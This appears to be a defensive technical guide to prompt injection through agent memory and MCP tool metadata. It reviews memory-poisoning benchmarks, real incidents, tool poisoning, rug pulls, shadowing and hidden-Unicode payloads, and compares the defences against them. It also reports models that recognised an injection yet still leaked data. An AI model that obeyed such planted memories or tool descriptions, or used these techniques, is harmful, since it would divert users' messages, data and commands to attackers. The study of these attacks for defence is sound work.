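Leaving out the forum would remove the most exposed source, but also every answer that only other customers have worked out. Before deciding, the company can take a few hundred real questions from past conversations, run them with and without each control, and count the correct answers, the refusals and the planted test passages that got through. If the forum is useful mainly for descaling tips, the assistant could use it for those, label them as advice from other customers, and take anything about warranties or replacements from the company's own records.

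## Memory writes and how to guard them

When a moderator deletes a malicious forum post and the espresso company rebuilds its index, searches stop returning the post, but any note the support assistant saved after reading it remains in memory. The note may not mention the forum, and the next time that customer gets in touch, the application will load it as established information about her.

Memory makes an attacker's job easier. To steer an assistant without memory, he has to get his text into the context window every time. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out that an assistant with memory has to save the text only once.

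### What an agent remembers

Dash and colleagues define an agent's memory as

$$\mathcal{M} = (S, W, R)$$

$S$ is the persistent store. The write function $W$ turns the contents of the context window into a change to the store, and the retrieval function $R$ takes a query and returns some of the stored entries. Ordinary software saves and fetches the entries, but a language model often decides what to save. The researchers found that agents typically save whatever the model chose without further checks, and later retrieve it without verifying its origin.

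*Factual memory* holds statements about the user or her surroundings, such as her address or the length of a warranty. *Experience memory* holds records of past tasks and how they turned out, so the agent can repeat what worked. *Procedural memory* holds steps that the agent loads and follows when a new task resembles an old one. A poisoned procedure can do the most damage because the agent carries it out, whereas the agent may weigh a false fact against other evidence.

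To poison any of these without direct access to the store, an outsider has to cause a write, control its content, and get the agent to retrieve the entry in a later session.

### Four write channels

Text can reach the store in four ways, which differ in what sets off the write and what determines the content.

| Channel | What sets off the write | What determines the content | In the support assistant |
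|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A request to remember something | The request | The customer asks it to remember that she prefers email |
| Standing policy | Any incoming text that seems to fit a rule in the system prompt | The model's reading of the rule | A rule says to save useful facts about the customer's machine |
| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session | The model's summary | The application condenses a long chat into a note |
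| Experience to procedure | A completed task that looks reusable | The model's judgement of which steps mattered | It saves the steps that resolved an E4 error |

An attacker can use the first channel if the model mistakes a sentence on a web page for a request from the user. The standing policy doesn't require a request. OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant that Dash and colleagues studied, had a system prompt with instructions to save relevant or important information, so an attacker only had to write something that looked relevant.

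Compaction gives an attacker two further advantages. A model writing a summary is likely to include a claim that appears several times in different words, because the repetition makes the claim look important. The length of the input also determines when compaction happens, so an attacker who controls a long document can make it likely that the agent summarises while his text is still in the context window.

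Some agents revise their saved procedures after each use and treat every step that ran without an error as confirmed. A malicious step that runs without an error would then become more firmly established, and later steps might come to depend on it. The researchers infer this from how such agents work. Their tests covered only one later session, so they don't show how quickly this would happen.

The espresso company's register has a single row for saved notes, but it should have one for each channel the assistant uses, because a control on one channel can leave the others unprotected. For instance, asking the customer before the assistant saves something at her request does not cover the summary that the application writes when she closes the chat.

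### MPBench

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases. In each case, the agent does an ordinary task that involves reading the attacker's text. When the session ends, another model checks the memory store for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. A new session then begins with a related question from the user, and the test records whether the planted entry affects the response.

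They ran it on OpenClaw and on HERMES, an agent from Nous Research, both with default settings and the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. Averaged over attack types, the agent saved the attacker's content in 34.25% of cases on OpenClaw and 66.67% on HERMES. Saved entries later changed the agent's behaviour 17.40% of the time on OpenClaw and 64.70% on HERMES.

As with poisoned passages, the chance that the whole attack works is the chance that the agent saves the malicious content multiplied by the chance that it later acts on what it saved. One type of attack asks the agent to save something once the user gives an ordinary reply such as "yes". HERMES saved the content in 76.00% of these cases and later acted on 92.76% of the saved entries, so the whole attack worked about 70% of the time. On OpenClaw the rates were 67.89% and 13.79%, so it worked about 9% of the time. The attack was more than seven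 times as likely to work on HERMES, even though the two agents saved the content at similar rates.

The "Overall" columns below contain the products for every type of attack.

| What the attacker writes | OpenClaw: written | Used later | Overall | HERMES: written | Used later | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request to remember something | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8% | 42.67% | 86.33% | 37% |
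| A request that waits for the user's reply | 67.89% | 13.79% | 9% | 76.00% | 92.76% | 70% |
| A claim repeated for the summary to pick up | 45.10% | 11.31% | 5% | 85.17% | 69.86% | 59% |
| A false fact in ordinary wording | 8.33% | 5.93% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 42.12% | 27% |
| An invented record of a past success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 4% | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26% |
| A bad step in a reusable procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% | 36% |

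OpenClaw has no results in the last row because it doesn't turn experience into procedures.

The agents' designs explain much of the difference. HERMES has a looser rule about what to save, and it starts compaction at only 2,200 characters, which a single long email can exceed. It also copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, so a poisoned entry is already in the model's context when the user's first message arrives. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool. Its low rates of later use therefore don't show that the model recognised the entries as malicious, since it may not have looked them up. An agent that seldom looks things up will also forget things the user wanted it to remember, which MPBench doesn't measure.

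The support assistant resembles HERMES in that it loads the customer's notes at the start of every session, but its actual risk could be quite different. Other models may behave differently from the one tested. In many cases, the attacker's text also arrived in a block labelled as untrusted beside the user's request, rather than through a tool. The label should have made the attacks harder, but nobody knows how a realistic delivery would have changed the rates.

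### Detectors and plausible facts

Dash and colleagues also ran four prompt injection detectors on the attacks. They divided the attacks into those with explicit signals, such as a command to remember something, and those that read like ordinary content.

| Detector | Attacks with explicit signals caught | Plausible content caught | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
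| PIGuard, retrained on memory attacks | 48.33% | 46.66% | 5.33% |
| CommandSans | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| DataFilter | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |
| PromptArmor | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |

PromptArmor, a research method that shares its name with the security company mentioned earlier, uses a large language model to look for injections. It did best by a wide margin but still missed more than half of the plausible content. DataFilter flagged harmless text more than twice as often as it flagged attacks. Retraining almost closed the gap for PIGuard, but the retrained version missed about half of both kinds.

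The gap was wider still in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026), which used emails and calendar invitations to attack personal assistants built on five memory systems and four models. Some messages gave orders, while others made polite requests or stated false facts, such as that a colleague's address had changed. PromptArmor, running on a GPT model, caught 85% of the orders and 6% of the polite versions. The researchers noticed that it reacted to an authoritative tone.

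The assistants in that test saved about 98% of the attackers' messages, far more than either agent in MPBench, because most of them were designed to record nearly everything they processed. On average, about 60% of the attacks then activated. The difference between 98% and OpenClaw's 34.25% suggests that a team can gain a lot of protection by having its assistant save less, even before it adds a detector. False facts in ordinary wording almost never worked on OpenClaw, even though detectors are bad at spotting them.

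### Harm that no single note reveals

A check run when a note is saved can use the note, its source and what the store already contains, but not the notes that will follow or the question that will retrieve them all. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how much this limitation matters, using 1,227 cases at three levels of difficulty.

At the first level, a single note is harmful by itself. A ticket comment might say that broken espresso machines now go to a different address, which belongs to the attacker. At the second level, the attacker splits the claim over several notes. One comment says that a second repair centre has opened, another says that it is faster, and a third gives its address. Each is unremarkable, but a model that reads all three may well send the machine there. At the third level, notes are dormant. An instruction to copy month-end reports to an extra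 address has no effect until somebody asks for a month-end report.

The researchers ran the cases on ten models and stored the notes in three formats. Without any defence, the planted notes produced the attacker's chosen response 62.55% of the time. The rate varied fairly little between models, from 54.67% for GPT-4o to 66.87% for GPT-5, so the stronger models of the time were no safer. With nothing malicious in memory, the models gave the right response 94.40% of the time.

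| Defence | All cases | One harmful note | Split over several notes | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.55% | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% |
| Ranking by source at retrieval | 52.42% | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% |
| Novelty filter at writing | 43.39% | 41.07% | 20.41% | 54.07% |
| Consistency check at writing | 20.09% | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% |
| A model that judges each write | 17.84% | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% |
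| Source ranking, novelty filter and consistency check combined | 10.7% | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% |

The consistency check compares a new note with each trusted note already in the store and computes a risk score:

$$r = \min(1,\ 0.45\,a + 0.35\,s + 0.20\,u)$$

Here $a$ is the overlap in wording between the new note and an earlier one, $s$ indicates whether the two give different email addresses, domains or similar details, and $u$ indicates whether the new note uses words such as "replace" or "switch". The check rejects the new note if the score exceeds 0.58. It is good at catching notes that openly contradict an earlier one, but less good at catching notes that add something new.

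Ranking by source multiplies each note's relevance by a weight for its origin, for example 0.7 for the user, 0.4 for a tool and 0.3 for another agent. This cut the success of attacks split across several notes by two thirds but hardly affected attacks that used a single note. The difference is probably because the search returned only three notes. A split attack is incomplete if any of its fragments drops out of the top three, while a single harmful note only has to stay among them.

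Gao and colleagues also traced where attacks stopped with write-time checks on. Split attacks failed most often at retrieval. In 38.59% of cases, every fragment got into the store but the search didn't return them all. When the search did return every fragment, they influenced the response 83.6% of the time. Dormant notes influenced the response in 47.16% of cases.

The researchers call split and dormant attacks structural blind spots for write-time checks, which is a little strong. The consistency check had no access to the later question, yet it cut the success rate of dormant attacks from 76.72% to 27.80%. Many of the notes planted in these attacks contain something odd from the start, such as an outside address. Checking notes when they are written is still worthwhile, though it misses much of the harm from split and dormant attacks.

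The 10.7% for the combined defence needs more caution, because it says little about what the defence would cost in use. The models still answered 93.77% of harmless questions correctly, but those tests involved no new notes, and the filters let the starting notes in without checking them. Suppose a customer writes that her email address has changed, and the wording overlaps with an old note by 0.6. The consistency check gives

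$$r = 0.45 \times 0.6 + 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.82$$

and rejects a perfectly genuine update. In a supplementary test of questions that depended on such updates, rejecting every write brought the attacks' success down to 3.70% and accuracy down to 2.20%. The cases were also fixed in advance, so nobody rewrote an attack to get past a particular defence.

### MINJA in a memory that isn't empty

One of the best-known attacks on agent memory is MINJA, which Dong and colleagues published in 2025. The attacker, an ordinary user of an agent whose users share one memory, asks questions that contain a false but plausible reason for treating one record as another. The agent saves these exchanges as examples and draws on them when another user asks a similar question. Dong and colleagues reported that over 95% of their injections succeeded and over 70% of attacks reached their goal on most datasets, according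 to Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*.

Sunil and colleagues suspected that such rates depended on idealised conditions. They tested an agent that answers hospital staff's questions from patient records. A successful attack makes the agent return the wrong patient's data. With an empty memory, the attack worked 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. They then put six genuine entries into the memory, two of them about the patient in question, and the rate fell to 6.67%. On a small Llama model, it fell from 52.94% to zero.

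When the agent retrieved ten entries for each question instead of three, the rate on GPT-4o-mini rose again to 38%. This is less worrying than it sounds because the test memory held only six genuine entries and four planted ones, so a search for ten would return all of them. A real system with thousands of entries would return a much smaller fraction.

The experiment tested only one pair of patients and 50 versions of the attack. The agent also found its memories by counting the character changes needed to turn one question into another, which is much cruder than comparing embeddings. The researchers expect a hospital's memory, with perhaps millions of records, to be far harder to poison, but size alone gave little protection against PoisonedRAG. The two good entries about the patient probably protected her in this test, and millions of entries about other people might have added very little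 protection.

The espresso company keeps separate notes for each customer, which blocks MINJA's route because an attacker who chats with the assistant can change only his own notes. But a new customer's memory is as empty as the one in the original tests, and a stranger's ticket comment or forum post can still be the first thing to reach it.

### Attacks on real products

In February 2025, Johann Rehberger published a way to plant text in the memory of Google's Gemini, which he called *delayed tool invocation*. Microsoft describes the same class of attack in a hypothetical scenario based on reports from Rehberger, Håkon Måløy and Gal Zror. In the scenario, a user opens a shared document that contains hidden instructions, and the assistant does nothing unusual. Days later, in an unrelated conversation, a message from the user triggers the instructions. The assistant updates its memory with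 the attacker's content, and from then on the attacker receives changes to the user's schedule.

The delay helps the attacker because a check that runs while the assistant reads the document finds no suspicious action. The assistant calls its memory tool later, just after the user has written something, so the call can look like a response to her. MPBench's requests that wait for a "yes" exploit the same weakness. Microsoft doesn't explain where the instructions stay in the meantime, but they must be somewhere the assistant can still read, such as a saved conversation. A team that guards only the store it calls "memory" could overlook instructions kept elsewhere.

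In February 2026, Microsoft's Defender researchers reported a more commercial use under the name *AI recommendation poisoning*. Someone manipulates an assistant's memory so that its later recommendations favour a particular product. For example, a repair shop could mention in the espresso company's ticket comments that it handles E4 errors quickly and cheaply, and an assistant that saves the remark might recommend the shop for months. The remark contains no command to detect and may even be true.

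Dash and colleagues cite both reports as real-world incidents, along with work by Unit 42 on agents built with Amazon Bedrock. Rehberger's was a researcher's demonstration, which proves that a product was vulnerable but not that anyone attacked its customers.

### Narrower write policies

The simplest defence is to limit what the assistant may save. For the espresso company, that could be a short form with the customer's machine model, preferred contact method and open ticket numbers. Ordinary software can check that a ticket number exists and that the contact method is on a list, and none of these fields has room for an instruction. But the assistant would forget everything the form doesn't cover, such as a customer's being hard of hearing and wanting written steps.

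If the notes have to be free text, a model can judge each one before it goes into the store. Torres and colleagues tested three policies of this kind in a system called AM-Sentry. The middle policy asks a model to score each candidate from 0 to 1 for future usefulness ($u$), reliability ($r$), how well it can identify the source ($o$) and the type of content ($t$). An instruction gets 1.0 for type, contact details get 0.1 and a plain fact gets 0. Software then computes

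$$U = 0.6\,u + 0.4\,r \qquad V = t\,(1 - o)$$

and admits the note if usefulness $U$ is above 0.4 and vulnerability $V$ is below 0.6.

The formula can admit a harmful note from an untrusted sender. Suppose the sender writes that a colleague's email address has changed. The source scores 0.2 and contact details score 0.1, so $V$ is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, far below the limit. If the model rates the information as essential, $U$ is at least 0.6, even with zero reliability, and the policy admits the note. A false change of address is one of the researchers' examples of an attack. This weakness may help explain why the middle policy let through 70% to 84% of the attacks with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

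Under the strictest policy, one model checks more directly whether a note could redirect messages, leak information or allow an unauthorised action, and a second model looks for signs that the note manipulated the first. This policy admitted 15% of attacks on average with three of the four models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, which handled the long checklist poorly. A company that uses a small model to save money on these checks may get very little protection from them.

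On the memory system the researchers examined most closely, the defences only slightly reduced the similarity between the assistant's answers and the reference answers. The 15% figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the weights by intuition and their attackers didn't adapt to the defence.

### Provenance that survives a summary

A note should record where its content came from, but this is harder for memory than for retrieved passages. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes how an agent can read an attacker's text on an untrusted web page, rewrite it in its own words and save the result. The note then looks like the agent's own harmless memory, and if the software records the agent as the author, the record no longer shows that the content came from the web page.

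Software can prevent this by giving each note the trust level of the least trusted content in the context window when the model wrote it. Like the similar rule for privileges that David C cites, this is safe but restrictive. Nearly every conversation with the support assistant includes a forum post or a ticket comment, so nearly every note would count as untrusted.

The company can avoid much of that drawback by writing notes in a separate step. When the chat ends, the application starts a fresh context window with only the customer's own messages and has the model summarise them. A forum post can't get into the note directly because it isn't in that context window, but text that the customer pasted into the chat still can. The note will also leave out useful information from other sources, such as a technician's comment that her pump needs replacing, so the assistant will have to look up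 the ticket again to find it.

A model's own estimate of a memory's trustworthiness is a poor substitute for a record of its source. Sunil and colleagues tried a defence that scored each candidate memory partly on a model's assessment. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 candidates, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of the accepted ones were poisoned. All 82 had a perfect score, so the later filter meant to hold back doubtful memories would have passed every one.

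### Quarantine, confirmation and expiry

The application can quarantine a note instead of accepting or rejecting it immediately, by holding it in a separate store that the assistant doesn't read. The note moves to the main store when a person approves it or a trusted source confirms it. A changed delivery address, for example, could stay in quarantine until the customer logs in and sees it on her account page. Dash and colleagues recommend quarantining entries from untrusted sources but didn't test it. The assistant can't use a genuine note while it is in quarantine.

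When a customer is asked to confirm a note, the application should show her its exact text and source in a separate dialogue box. A "yes" in the chat isn't enough, because an attacker can get the model to treat her answer to another question as consent. The software also has to store her approval separately from the note, because an attacker can include a phrase such as "confirmed by the user" in the note's text. One of the simple filters in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) admits risky text if it contains such a phrase.

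People who frequently see such boxes will click through them, so the company should reserve them for notes that could redirect a machine, a payment or a message. Confirmation also works only for things the customer knows. She can vouch for her address, but not for a note that E4 errors qualify for a free replacement.

Notes can also expire. A report of a fault could lapse when the ticket closes, and a preference might last a year. Expiry limits how long a poisoned note can do harm, even if nobody discovers it, but a dormant note may still be triggered before it expires. A rewritten note should keep its original expiry date, so that the assistant can't extend a note's life by rereading it and saving a new version.

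A gentler method is to rank notes lower as they age. This suits information that goes out of date, but it gives an attacker's new note an advantage over the customer's older, genuine one.

### Checks at retrieval

Some dormant notes are easier to recognise at retrieval, when the assistant also has the user's question. For example, an instruction about month-end reports looks more suspicious when the user has just asked for one. AM-Sentry's retrieval screen has a model compare each note with the current request and drop notes that are irrelevant, contradict trusted information or contain instructions from an untrusted source. Together with the strictest write policy, the screen brought the success rate of the complete attack below 12% on average for each of the three stronger models, and to 20% for Llama.

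Almost all the notes such a screen reads will be harmless. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured the side effects of four defences on ordinary conversations with no attacks. Each set-up was run three times on five long conversations, which had 750 messages and 255 questions in total.

| Defence | Extra tokens | What it blocked or withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Search for known injection phrases | 0% | Nothing |
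| Provenance check | 0% | Nothing |
| A model that looks for anomalies at writing | 1.5% | 9 of 2,250 messages |
| A model that screens each memory at retrieval | 3.0% | 2.2% of the memories it judged |

None of these defences detectably reduced the accuracy of the agent's answers, but the margins of error ran from 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed. The measured loss of zero for the provenance check doesn't show whether the check reduces accuracy, because the conversations carried no record of origin and the software treated every message as the user's own.

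The 2.2% figure understates how much the screen at retrieval interfered. The agent retrieved ten memories for each question, and the screen withheld at least one of them for 14.9% of questions. A reviewer who didn't know which set-up the memories came from checked 50 of the withheld ones and found that the content justified only 2 of the decisions. Accuracy probably held up because the agent had other memories to rely on or didn't need the missing one.

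Bhowmik's screen judged each memory without seeing the question or the message the memory came from, so a screen given that information might make fewer mistakes. But the support assistant may have only three or four notes on a customer, and losing one of those could matter more than losing one of ten. The company can reduce the risk by having the screen flag doubtful notes for staff to review instead of silently dropping them, while ordinary software prevents the assistant from acting on flagged notes.

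### Microsoft 365's protections

Microsoft has described how it protects the memory of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Classifiers scan content for injections and remove any they find before the content is stored. A second check, called Task Adherence, compares the assistant's call to its memory tool with what the user seems to want. Microsoft says Copilot is designed to run this check on every explicit memory write. Microsoft doesn't say whether the check also covers notes that the assistant infers from a conversation, and three of the four write channels work by such inference.

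Saved memories follow the same rules as a user's other mailbox data, including encryption, separation between customer organisations and retention policies. When a memory changes, Copilot records the event in the organisation's audit log. Security staff can search for the MemoryUpdated field in Microsoft Defender and Sentinel and combine it with other records, for example to raise an alert when a memory changes soon after a user opens an outside document.

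Microsoft also sets out five principles for designing memory. Some of them describe existing protections better than others.

| Principle | What Microsoft says it has in place |
|---|---|
| Establish the user's intent and the content's provenance before saving | Classifiers and Task Adherence. It doesn't describe the provenance record that each memory carries. |
| Enforce boundaries with software outside the model | Separation between organisations, encryption and access policies |
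| Treat each retrieval as a decision about risk | No specific check at retrieval |
| Let security teams see a memory's whole life | Audit events for updates. Tracing a memory from its source to its later effects is still a goal. |
| Keep users in control | An organisation-wide setting for personalisation, and tools for finding and removing data |

The principles fit the published research well. For example, Gao and colleagues' results support checking a memory again when the assistant retrieves it, because a note that was harmless when saved can do damage in combination with others.

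A customer can test the audit events by saving a memory and looking for the entry in the log. The classifiers and Task Adherence are harder to assess, because Microsoft gives no figures for how many malicious writes they stop or how many genuine ones they reject. OWASP also has a project for protecting agents' memory, Agent Memory Guard, and a team considering it should ask for the same figures. The share of attacks blocked should be reported separately for commands and plausible facts, because an average would hide a gap as large as PromptArmor's, which blocked 85% of commands but 6% of plausible facts.

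## Tool descriptions and schemas as untrusted input

The espresso company reviewed its ticketing supplier's tool metadata once, when it approved the supplier. Since then, the support assistant has read whatever descriptions the supplier's server returned, and has often treated them as some of the most trusted text in its context window.

### How an application finds its tools

In MCP, a *server* offers tools, and a *client*, the part of the application that handles the connection, asks for them. The client sends a request called `tools/list`. The current revision of the standard dates from 28 July 2026, and its page on the subject, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), sets out what comes back. Besides each tool's name, description and parameter schema, the server can supply a display title, icons, a schema for the results, and annotations such as a claim that the tool only reads data.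 The definition of the function that opens a repair ticket might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "create_repair",
  "description": "Opens a repair ticket for a customer's machine.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "serial": { "type": "string", "description": "Serial number" },
      "fault": { "type": "string", "description": "What is wrong" }
    },
    "required": ["serial", "fault"]
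  }
}
```

The supplier writes a tool's entire definition, including the short descriptions inside the schema, which are easy to overlook. The application copies the definition into the context window, where it normally stays for the whole conversation. The client sends a `tools/call` request, and the server runs code, only after the model outputs a tool call.

The server also specifies how long the client may treat the list as fresh. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) describes this period as a hint and notes that the server may change its tools sooner. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) examined software libraries for building agents and found that each requests the list at most once per session, so a changed description usually arrives with the next session.

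### Why approving each call comes too late

Many applications ask the user to approve a tool call before it runs. By then, a harmful tool description has already affected the model, which read it when the session began. The security company Trail of Bits called this *line jumping* in April 2025. In the company's *Jumping the line* (2025), a tool description contained a false claim that the user's operating system required a certain prefix on every command. The prefix opened the files in the user's home directory to everyone on the machine. The models tested added it to commands they ran through other, legitimate tools. The user never had a chance to refuse the malicious tool because the model never called it.

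A tool description can cause harm without any tool call. It can lead a coding assistant to suggest subtly insecure code, or lead an assistant that summarises security alerts to leave one out.

Approval can still stop some of these attacks. The maintainers of MCP's development kit, responding to Shaikh and Montaruli's report of the problem, said that the protection lies in the application's review of tool calls. They have a point, because a person who sees the full address on an outgoing email can stop a diverted message. But this works only if the approval dialogue shows every argument and the person knows what each should be. As Trail of Bits points out, people often consult an assistant about things they don't know well, which makes an altered command hard for them to notice. The espresso company's assistant has a further problem because only the customer is there to approve its calls.

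### Three attacks through tool metadata

Invariant Labs, a company that builds security tools for agents, published the first account of these attacks on 1 April 2025. Its *MCP Security Notification* describes three of them.

In *tool poisoning*, the tool's description contains instructions to the model from the start. Invariant Labs built a tool that appeared to add two numbers, then connected it to Cursor, a coding agent. Extra text in the description led the agent to read a credentials file and the user's private SSH key, which gives access to other computers, and to pass them to the tool in a spare parameter. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation dialogue didn't show the key.

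In a *rug pull*, the server provides a harmless tool description, then changes it after the user approves the tool. Even a careful review before approval finds nothing wrong.

*Shadowing* occurs when one server's tool description changes how the model uses a tool from another server. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted email server and a malicious server that offered only a tool for adding numbers. The malicious tool's description included a false rule about the email tool, and the agent then sent every message to the attacker, even when the user named a different recipient. The log showed only calls to the trusted email tool. Willison commented at the time that combining tools this way makes a model very vulnerable to confused-deputy attacks.

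An attacker can combine all three attacks by waiting until a tool is approved, then editing its description to add a rule about someone else's tool. These demonstrations on one product show that the attacks were possible, but don't measure how often they succeed.

Later researchers found versions of this attack that are harder to recognise. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) cites work in which promotional wording in a tool's metadata made models choose it over trusted alternatives. For example, describing a courier's tool as "the preferred option for all repairs" includes no instruction and might be honest marketing. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) mentions an attack called ShareLock that is spread across several tool descriptions, much as an attacker can split a claim across several saved notes. A reviewer who approves the tools one at a time could miss it.

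### Malicious code and harmful results

People sometimes use "tool poisoning" for anything harmful that a tool does. The differences between these attacks matter to defenders because comparing a tool's description with an approved copy detects only some of them.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | When it takes effect | Does comparison with the approved definition reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
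| Instructions in the original description | The metadata at approval | When the model reads the tool list | No, the approved copy contains them |
| Description changed after approval | The metadata later on | When the application next fetches the list | Yes |
| Interference with another server's tool | The metadata of any connected server | When the model uses the other tool | Only if the text arrived after approval |
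| Malicious tool code | The program behind the tool | When the tool runs | No |
| Harmful tool results | Text that the tool returns, such as a ticket comment | When the model reads the result | No |

The tampered update to Amazon's Q coding extension, mentioned earlier, spans these categories. It delivered a prompt, so it worked through words as a poisoned description does, but it came inside a software package, as malicious code does. Comparing tool definitions would not have caught it, but holding back the update until somebody had reviewed it might have.

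Published flaws in MCP software show a similar mixture. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, lists five, though their publication isn't evidence that anyone exploited them. In one, a server for controlling a simulated iPhone passed the model's arguments to a command shell without checking them, so an injected instruction from any source could run as a command on the developer's computer. That flaw has to be fixed in the server's code, and it could exist even if the tool's description were honest. In another, a malicious server could use its reply during login to run commands on the client's computer, even if the model made no mistake. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats such flaws as separate from tool poisoning but traces both to weak checks on the data that passes through tool interfaces.

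The security company Praetorian demonstrated an attack that didn't require either of the tools involved to have a suspicious description. An attacker posted an encoded command in a Slack workspace, and Slack's official MCP server returned it along with the other messages. The model then passed the messages to a second, malicious tool, which was supposed to analyse them but instead decoded the command and ran it.

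### How often poisoned descriptions succeed

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, made the first large measurement of tool poisoning, using 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. They added a tool with a poisoned description to the model's context alongside the legitimate ones, then made an ordinary request, such as to create a file. An attack counted as successful if the model called a legitimate tool to carry out the instructions in the poisoned description. The paper reports 1,348 cases, although its breakdown by type of attack adds up to 1,497.

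Across 20 model settings, attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b with its reasoning mode off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that changed one detail of a call the user wanted, such as an email's recipient, succeeded most often, at 46.7%. Even the model that refused most often did so in less than 3% of cases. These success rates exclude runs in which the model called the poisoned tool itself. Such runs made up 18.9% of failed attacks and could also be dangerous.

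Wang and colleagues also moved injections written for tool results into tool descriptions, where almost none worked. They suggest that an injection in a description needs to state when the model should act. A team therefore can't assume that its tests with harmful tool results show how a model will respond to harmful descriptions, or the reverse.

One study concluded that more capable models are often easier to attack because they follow instructions better. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate against Qwen3-8b from 14.0% to 41.8%. Size had a less consistent effect, since Qwen3-14b resisted attacks better than Qwen3-8b with reasoning on or off.

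Shaikh and Montaruli's July 2026 test covers newer models. They ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models through 11 agent frameworks and OpenAI's plain interface, with tools that really executed and a planted secret to steal. An attack counted as successful if the agent made a call containing the attacker's address or the secret, read a planted file, or contacted the attacker's server. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of runs. The secret verifiably reached the receiving server in only 255 of the 2,113 successes, but this understates the danger because in about half of the successes the agent called one of the malicious server's own tools, which only recorded the call.

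Comparing models from the same developer shows whether the newer or larger ones still do worse.

| Developer | Older or smaller model | Newer or larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 14.5% | Claude Sonnet 5: 1.9% |
| OpenAI | GPT-OSS-120B: 38.1% | GPT-5.5: 12.4% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2: 21.6% | Mistral Large 3: 43.7% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout: 28.1% | Llama 4 Maverick: 44.1% |
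| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1: 3.6% | DeepSeek-V3.2: 44.0% |

More capable models are no longer more vulnerable, but they aren't reliably safer either. Rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation is developers' investment in safety training, but they didn't test that. They also acknowledge that some models may have been trained on similar attacks, since the scenarios came from published techniques.

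The better models now often recognise the attack, but recognising it doesn't always stop them from complying. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 runs, citing the poisoned description as the reason. Claude Sonnet 5 failed only ten times, but in four of those runs it identified the injection and still sent the data.

DeepSeek-R1's low figure looks doubtful, because attacks on a model of that name succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox. The two tests use different scenarios and definitions of success, but the gap is very large. The model may have seldom completed tool calls in the newer set-up. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how well the models did ordinary tasks, so a model that was bad at using tools would look safe. The same doubt applies to the 4.1% figure for Gemma 3 27B, an older and fairly small model.

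Attackers can also improve their wording. *MCP-ITP* (2026) generates poisoned descriptions automatically, and Shaikh and Montaruli report that it succeeded up to 84.2% of the time while evading detection. In their own work, they tested every model on the same scenarios, so the low rates for the newest Claude models don't show how those models would do against an attacker who kept revising a description.

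The choice of framework made little difference, because none of the frameworks inspects descriptions. Nine of the twelve set-ups had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The other three differed for incidental reasons. One framework, AG2, had a rate of 4.6%, mostly because it rarely completed the outgoing call the attacker wanted.

### Reviewing a definition before the model reads it

A company can begin with a *catalogue* that holds the exact definition of each approved tool, and have its application ignore everything else. A *registry*, a shared directory of MCP servers, may help it find candidates, but a listing doesn't mean that anyone has reviewed the server. Shaikh and Montaruli's attacker gets in through such a listing or package. Stacklok, a company that sells software for managing MCP servers, argues that the operator of a curated registry could inspect a server's source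 code and confirm, for example, that a tool marked as read-only never writes anything. This would be useful, but it requires access to the code, which the ticketing supplier may not give.

The reviewer has to read the full definition as the model will receive it, because approval screens often shorten or omit text and an attacker can use characters that a screen doesn't display. Rashidi tried eight techniques for delivering harmful metadata, and in all eight the text reached the model's input. Four also passed a simple filter for suspicious phrases. Of those four, only one went unnoticed by a person looking at the approval screen, because it used a block of Unicode characters with no visible form. *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (Trail of Bits, 2025) described a similar trick with codes that control a terminal's display, which the version of Claude Code that Trail of Bits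 tested didn't filter.

Rashidi's test didn't involve a model, so it shows only that the hidden text arrives. In Shaikh and Montaruli's test, a scenario based on Unicode encoding failed in all 209 runs. Models may often ignore such text, but the review software can still reject invisible characters or print them as visible codes, since a legitimate tool description rarely needs them.

In a tool description, a reviewer should be suspicious of any rule about another server's tool, any request for data the tool doesn't need, and any claim that the model must consult the tool first. The descriptions on the hardened servers in *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) contain no policy. If suppliers did the same, a rule in a description would stand out.

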